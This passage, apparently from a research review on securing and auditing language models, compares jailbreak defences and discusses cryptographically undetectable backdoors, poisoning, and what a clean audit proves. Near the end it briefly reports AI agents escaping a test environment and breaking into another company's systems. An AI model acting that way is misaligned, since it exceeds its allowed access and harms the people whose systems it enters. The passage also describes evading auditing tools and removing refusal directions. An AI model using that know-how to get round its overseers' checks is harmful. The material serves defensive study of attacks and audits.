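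LAT's data and computing requirements are also falling. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) criticises earlier LAT methods for needing more than 150,000 examples, and reports comparable robustness after training on abstract character traits with a thousandth as many examples. Chen and colleagues needed only 3,000 prompts. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces computation by training small changes to the activations instead of all the weights, but so far only for models that classify text.

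### Circuit breakers and SAE steering

Circuit breakers also train a model's internal states, but they have no inner attack. They make the model's activations on harmful content as different as possible from what they were, while keeping its activations on harmless content the same:

loss = *a* · max(0, cos(*h*_old, *h*_new)) + *b* · ‖*k*_old − *k*_new‖

The *h*'s are activations on harmful content and the *k*'s are activations on harmless content, before and after training. The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term becomes zero once the harmful activations have turned by 90 degrees. Training starts with all the emphasis on the first term and gradually shifts emphasis to the second until the two count equally. A circuit breaker disrupts the model's ability to produce a harmful answer, whereas LAT teaches the model to refuse,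 and the circuit-broken model's reply may turn into gibberish.

Assogba and colleagues tested both methods on the same attacks they used to test their SAE steering, which adds back the features that jailbreaks suppress. Each cell gives the safety score, then the score for following ordinary instructions. The reminder is a short instruction to behave responsibly, added to each prompt.

| Defence | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
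|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 / 65.7 | 56.2 / 81.1 | 67.5 / 84.5 | 53.3 / 80.2 |
| Reminder | 60.1 / 67.7 | 63.8 / 80.6 | 77.3 / 84.8 | 64.1 / 82.0 |
| SAE steering, loss up to 10 points | 63.3 / 56.4 | 70.5 / 71.9 | 74.1 / 77.7 | 70.4 / 72.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 83.2 / 46.3 | 87.4 / 35.0 | 74.3 / 85.3 | 86.2 / 77.0 |
| LAT | 91.3 / 44.6 | 99.3 / 25.7 | 99.8 / 17.4 | 79.5 / 76.5 |

LAT has the highest safety score on three of the four models, but it badly damaged Llama 3.1. The model's ability to follow instructions collapsed, its fluency fell from 99.8 to 31.6, and some of its safety score probably reflects replies too garbled to be harmful. On Qwen, LAT raised safety by 26 points, and no measure of usefulness fell by as much as four points. Sheshadri and colleagues saw only small losses on the closely related Llama 3 8B, so the damage may come more from the settings than from LAT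 itself. Developers will probably need to tune LAT for each model.

The case against circuit breakers is weaker than the original comparison suggests. Assogba and colleagues conclude that circuit breakers generally did worst, because fluency fell almost to zero on three models. But they measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, where a circuit breaker is supposed to disrupt the output. Scores for following ordinary instructions are a fairer measure, and they show serious damage to the two Gemma models and very little to Qwen.

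A developer can adjust the strength of SAE steering while the model runs, or turn it off, whereas LAT and circuit breakers each produce a model with one fixed trade-off. Assogba and colleagues report that, at a stronger setting, steering was about as safe as LAT on Llama 3.1 and preserved much more of the model's usefulness. At the mild setting in the table, though, it did worse on that model than the reminder. Because a reminder takes very little effort to add, any of these methods should outperform one before a developer adopts it.

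LAT and circuit breakers also had about twice as much training data as the steering method, so the table is only a rough guide to which technique is better.

### From perturbed activations to text

Users attack a model with text, so LAT is useful only if resistance to internal perturbations also protects against text attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues found that LAT made two such attacks, PAIR and GCG, much less effective, even though they didn't train on PAIR prompts or GCG strings. This may be partly because the perturbations reach a wide range of internal states, including many that a prompt could also produce.

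The perturbed states only partly overlap with the states that prompts can produce. Many perturbed states correspond to no prompt, so some of the training defends against attacks that nobody can carry out with text, which may explain part of the loss in usefulness. Some prompts also produce states that no perturbation reached. Suppose a harmful request puts the activations at 10 on some scale, and the limit on δ is 6. Training then covers everything from 4 to 16, but the same request written as code might put the activations at 2.

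CodeChameleon seems to be a case of this. Targeted LAT lowered the average harm score on Qwen by about two thirds, but it lowered the CodeChameleon score only from 23.3 to 19.9. Target-free LAT reduced that score to 6.3, presumably because some of its directions made the model answer in code. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method still explores only straight-line changes near the model's normal states, and that real jailbreaks probably vary in more complicated ways.

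A prompt in plain language can be enough to jailbreak a hardened model. Sheshadri and colleagues found their hardened Llama 3 difficult to jailbreak by hand, but it still answered a dangerous question when they framed it as curiosity about a history lesson.

### Attackers who adapt

PAIR, which revises its prompt after each refusal, succeeded against the LAT version of Llama 3 only 3.3% of the time. TAP, a similar attack that explores several lines of revision at once, did better in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. It had the highest harm score of the seven attacks against target-free LAT on two of the three models, 11.6 on Qwen and 11.2 on Mistral. In their comparison, Assogba and colleagues report no PAIR results for LAT or circuit breakers.

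People adapt their attacks better than these programs do. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested four defences against six automated attacks and against expert red teamers, who could hold a whole conversation. The red teamers succeeded markedly more often, and they also recovered hazardous biology information from a model that had supposedly unlearned it. Their 537 successful conversations are now public, and developers can use them for testing.

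An attacker who has the weights can do much more, and LAT may even help the attacker. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal direction from three versions of Llama 2 7B and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each still refused. The ordinary chat model refused 20.4%, a version trained with perturbed embeddings refused 38.1%, and one trained with the untargeted form of LAT refused 16.9%.

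The difference between the LAT model and the ordinary model is small enough to be chance, but LAT clearly didn't help, probably because it made refusal simpler inside the model. In the LAT model, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the ordinary model. Removing the LAT model's refusal direction also suppressed refusal most effectively in the other two versions.

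Casper and colleagues did not intend LAT to stop attackers who can change a model's activations. Abbas and colleagues' result matters little for a model whose weights stay secret, but a developer who publishes the weights has to assume that somebody will remove the refusal direction or retrain the model on a few examples. Circuit breakers have the same problem. Zhong and Raghunathan undid one by removing directions they found in the weight difference.

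### Checking a repair

The developer should first repeat the original attack on both the old and the repaired model, many times if the output is partly random. If an automated search produced the attack, the developer has to run the search again on the repaired model, because a string tuned to the old weights may fail on the new ones for reasons unrelated to the repair. To see how much LAT contributed, the developer can compare the repaired model with a copy of the old one that received the same amount of ordinary refusal training.

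The next test should use kinds of attack that were not used in training. A developer who tested targeted LAT on Qwen only with GCG would have seen the harm score fall from 49.9 to 6.9 and might have declared the model fixed. Adding CodeChameleon would have revealed the remaining weakness. The tests should also include translated and past-tense requests, and at least some long conversations with human red teamers. Somebody should read a sample of the replies, since most graders count gibberish as safe.

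Measuring wrong refusals takes more prompts than developers might expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version of the model needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

harmless prompts. For a rise from 10% to 12%, that is about 3,800. Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number. The set should include ordinary requests as well as borderline ones, and the developer should test general skills separately. On Llama 3.1, a knowledge test alone would have shown a drop of 9.5 points and missed the collapse in following instructions.

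Repairs to backdoors are harder to check because the developer may not know the trigger. The developer could plant a second backdoor, with a known trigger and similar behaviour, in a copy of the model and apply the same repair to the copy. If the planted backdoor survives, the original probably does too. If it disappears, the original may be gone as well, but this evidence is weaker because the two backdoors may work differently.

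LAT also changes the weights throughout the model, so earlier audit results no longer fully apply. The developer should repeat any scans for backdoors and hidden behaviours on the repaired version, especially as Casper and colleagues found that LAT can strengthen an existing backdoor.

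## What a clean audit result proves

Suppose an auditor scans a model for backdoors and finds none. The auditor can't certify that the model has no backdoor, but the clean result still counts as evidence. Its strength depends on *s*, the share of backdoored models that the scanner catches, and *f*, the share of clean models that it wrongly flags:

odds of a backdoor after a clean scan = odds before the scan × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*)

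Microsoft's trigger scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. At those rates, a clean scan multiplies the odds that a model has a backdoor by 5/41, or about 0.12. If one in 100 models had a backdoor, about one in 800 of those that passed the scan would have one.

The calculation holds only for backdoors like the 41 in the test. If the scanner catches some other kind no more often than it flags clean models, *s* equals *f*, the fraction is 1, and a clean scan is no evidence that the model lacks that kind. Cryptographers have proved that such backdoors exist, at least in some models.

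### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it. The bank can test the model on thousands of past applications and see nothing wrong.

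They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. In computer science, a test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They can prove different things depending on what the tester sees.

If one-way functions exist, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from a black-box tester, who sees only inputs and outputs. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography already depends on them. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Finding a trigger would be as hard as forging a signature, so red teaming would not expose the backdoor, however long it lasted.

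*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that an auditor who inspects the weights can easily discover the part of the model that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that producing a working trigger remains infeasible even with the full description of the model. An audit report should therefore distinguish "we found no trigger" from "we found nothing unusual".

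A white-box tester sees the architecture, every weight and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can escape this tester too, but only in a much narrower class of models. Their main example is a network with one hidden layer that learns from random Fourier features:

*h*(*x*) = sign of [*w*₁cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂cos(2π(*g*₂·*x* + *b*₂)) + …]

The training program draws the *g*'s and *b*'s at random, never changes them, and learns only the *w*'s. An attacker can replace the random draws with numbers that look just as random but contain a hidden pattern, which the key exploits. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is too hard even for quantum computers. The attacker can run exactly the algorithm the customer asked for on the customer's data and cheat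 only in the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

Language models are far from the setting of this proof. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which the attacker can then imitate, and that nobody knows the distribution of a trained model's weights. The proof also avoids the problem of carrying a hidden signal through many layers.

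Theorists later extended the result to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the scrambled version came from, but it is still impractical. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), even the models without backdoors in that proof have to contain scrambled circuits. Ordinary chatbots presumably don't contain them, so an auditor who found a scrambled circuit in one would have good reason to be suspicious.

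### Recognising a trigger when someone uses it

Because a backdoor can escape every test before release, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task for the defender. They ask whether the defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives, and they set this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
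2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The random choice of trigger is essential because an attacker who could choose the trigger could make the honest and backdoored functions symmetric, and the defender could then only guess which was which.

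A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, but not otherwise. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For a network with billions of weights, *d* is presumably enormous, so the guarantee would cover only very rare triggers.

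To test whether an input triggers a backdoor, the defender runs the suspect function on a sample of ordinary inputs, learns a new function from the answers, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input being tested. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 has only about an 18% chance of including any affected input, so the new function will usually give the answer the suspect function would have given without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

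With realistic computing power, the method works for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for programs in general, again assuming that obfuscation is possible. Nobody knows whether language models belong to a class that can be defended efficiently.

They also found a defence for decision trees that looks inside the function. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which holds the answer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs many questions to single them out, so the defender only has to count the questions on an input's path. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep less than once in a million times, so a path that long is very suspicious.

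An interpretability tool that did the same for neural networks would be extremely useful, but the task is hard even for simple logical formulas. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula in which each step receives only combinations of inputs that are common in normal use, so a monitor that checked each step for unusual activity would miss the trigger. They list very few working defences of this type and call for more research on them.

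### Jailbreaks and ordinary attackers

None of these theorems is about jailbreaks. The proofs compare an honest model with a tampered one, while a jailbreak works on the honest model, and people find jailbreaks by trial and error without any secret key. So an auditor who misses a jailbreak cannot cite the theorems as an excuse. Even a perfect certificate that nobody had planted a backdoor would not rule out jailbreaks.

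The theorems also assume that the attacker uses cryptography to build the backdoor. Most attackers would probably just add poisoned examples to the training data, which gives them much less protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this with a short argument. A model that picks up a backdoor from poisoned examples has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model wouldn't learn it from the poisoned examples either.

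Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, which the weights don't provide. They might come from red teaming or from investigating an attack. The auditor usually has none before release, so the proof is more useful after an incident than in a first audit. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as Microsoft's team did when it changed fewer than ten neurons.

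### Code audits can't be complete either

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a perfect bug detector for software. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has it. Every static analysis tool must therefore miss some flaws, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer.

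Companies are right to keep paying for code audits. The theorem is about all possible programs, and the ones people write contain many mistakes of familiar kinds. An audit that finds half of these mistakes leaves attackers with half as many to exploit. The same reasoning applies to audits of weights, as long as the tools find flaws that real models have.

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a language model with a limit on input length, because an auditor could in principle try every input, although there are far too many to try in practice.

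A code reviewer can also reject code that nobody can explain. If a loan program contained a signature check with no business purpose, or a block of scrambled instructions, the reviewer could send it back. An auditor can't reject weights for being unreadable, because honest training also produces weights that nobody can read. Christiano and colleagues consider it plausible that ordinary training could unintentionally obfuscate a model, in an informal sense.

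### How far formal proofs reach

A mathematical proof, unlike sampling, could cover every input, and understanding a model's mechanism can make such a proof much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on very small transformers that take four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer and about 8,300 weights, compared with 70 billion for the largest Llama models in the auditing experiments.

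The researchers first worked out how the models did the task. A single attention head attends most to the larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The researchers used this mechanism to avoid checking every input separately, and compared the results for 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
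|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the separate paths through the model to check fewer cases | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the detailed explanation of how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, without one technique for combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about one four-millionth of the computation of the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the computation further lowers the guarantee much more. An explanation always leaves some small numbers in the weights unaccounted for, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. In some versions, this assumption reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%, although the models were almost always right. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks will have the same problem, since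 there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

These guarantees also wouldn't rule out a backdoor. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows for mistakes on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a backdoor needs only one such input. An auditor would want a guarantee about the worst input instead of the average. The auditor would also need an exact definition of a wrong answer, which is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers but very hard when a wrong answer is one that helps someone make a weapon.

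Later work has added new kinds of components and claims, but the models are still small:

- *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for a feed-forward network that adds numbers the way a clock does. Gross and colleagues' models had no feed-forward part.
- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check claims about small circuits within a stated set of inputs. It doesn't attempt to verify whole language models.
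- *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies findings in synthetic transformers of up to four layers. Its practical example, which removes unneeded parts of a model, has 1,218 parameters.

Another obstacle is that people have had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build such a proof from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, but so far only in principle.

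Some researchers settle for good estimates instead of proofs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, estimates a network's average output from its weights without running it on samples. A method like this could eventually estimate the rate of failures too rare to show up in tests. So far it works on wide, untrained feed-forward networks with random weights.

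### What an audit report should state

Readers of an audit report need to know what a clean result covers, because the error rates in the odds formula apply to particular attackers and conditions, which can change.

In *Symmetry Defeats Auditing*, Merrill and Medley (2026) adapted seven fine-tuned models to evade one weight-based auditing tool. The tool's detection rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 20%. Even at 20%, with no false alarms, a clean result would reduce the odds of a flaw by only a fifth. Auditors should therefore report separate error rates for attackers who know about the tool and those who don't, or say that nobody has measured the rate for attackers who know about it.

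Identical weights can also behave differently on different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that accuracy on one set of competition maths problems varied by up to 9% across 12 configurations. Auditors should record which type of chip they test a model on, so that others can repeat the tests and the developer knows whether the product runs in the same way.

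A useful report on a backdoor scan might contain entries like these:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Someone poisoned the fine-tuning data to plant a fixed trigger phrase, without knowing about the scanner. Jailbreaks, hidden behaviours and direct edits to the weights are out of scope. |
| Access | Weights and activations for ten working days, but no training data |
| Tools and error rates | Trigger scanner, which caught 36 of 41 backdoored test models and flagged 0 of 13 clean ones |
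| Hardware and settings | Type and number of chips, batch size, number format and software version |
| Exact model | A cryptographic hash of every weight file, tokenizer file and adapter |

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single bit of the file. It ties the audit result to one checkpoint, so a reader can tell that it doesn't cover a later fine-tuned or compressed version.

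The access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks to act as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and what they could see. For measuring whether a classifier treats two groups equally, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model. For detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answers for others, internal access was decisive. For spotting lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, seeing one hidden layer made the crucial difference, but seeing more layers didn't always help with kinds of lies the auditor hadn't trained on. An auditor should decide what to look for before negotiating access, and may be able to accept more queries in place of some internal access.

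Goyal and colleagues also describe how narrow an outside investigation can be. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the only external inquiry was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. Their findings may be entirely correct, but a reader who didn't know these conditions would be too confident that there were no problems beyond those reported.

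Templates for disclosing such limits already exist. Goyal and colleagues mention a proposal for "audit cards" that record the level and type of access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies.

### Provenance and limited permissions

An audit can miss a well-hidden backdoor, so a buyer also needs protection that doesn't depend on finding it. A little extra training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that behaves identically but doesn't change when trained further by the standard method.

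A reliable record of how the developer made the model is more useful. A signature on the weights can't show that the training was honest, but Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a stronger record, a mathematical proof from the trainer that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone is enough to plant their white-box backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also suits only customers who know exactly how to train the model and are just renting the computers, which excludes almost everyone who downloads a language model or buys access to one.

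Partial records can still help. Christiano and colleagues proved that some backdoors evade every efficient defence, but in their proof a defender who had the secret used to build the function could easily detect the trigger. They hope that access to the whole training process, including the data, might also make up for weights that nobody can read, so an auditor should ask for training records along with the weights.

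If the records are false, the access limits that Microsoft's researchers recommend still contain the damage. The buyer can set stricter limits when the audit was less thorough, for example by letting a lightly audited model summarise public documents but not run commands on a server.

### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Outside audits are about to become more common. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The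 Jerusalem Post.

The commitment, as Reuters reports it, doesn't mention access to weights, activations or training data. A company could apparently meet it by hiring a firm that only sends prompts to the finished product, and that firm could not detect a signature-based backdoor even in principle. The companies may still give their auditors much more access than that.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the same date. The committees could use that review to ask what access the auditor has, which models the contract covers, and whether the auditor may publish the limits of its work along with the results.
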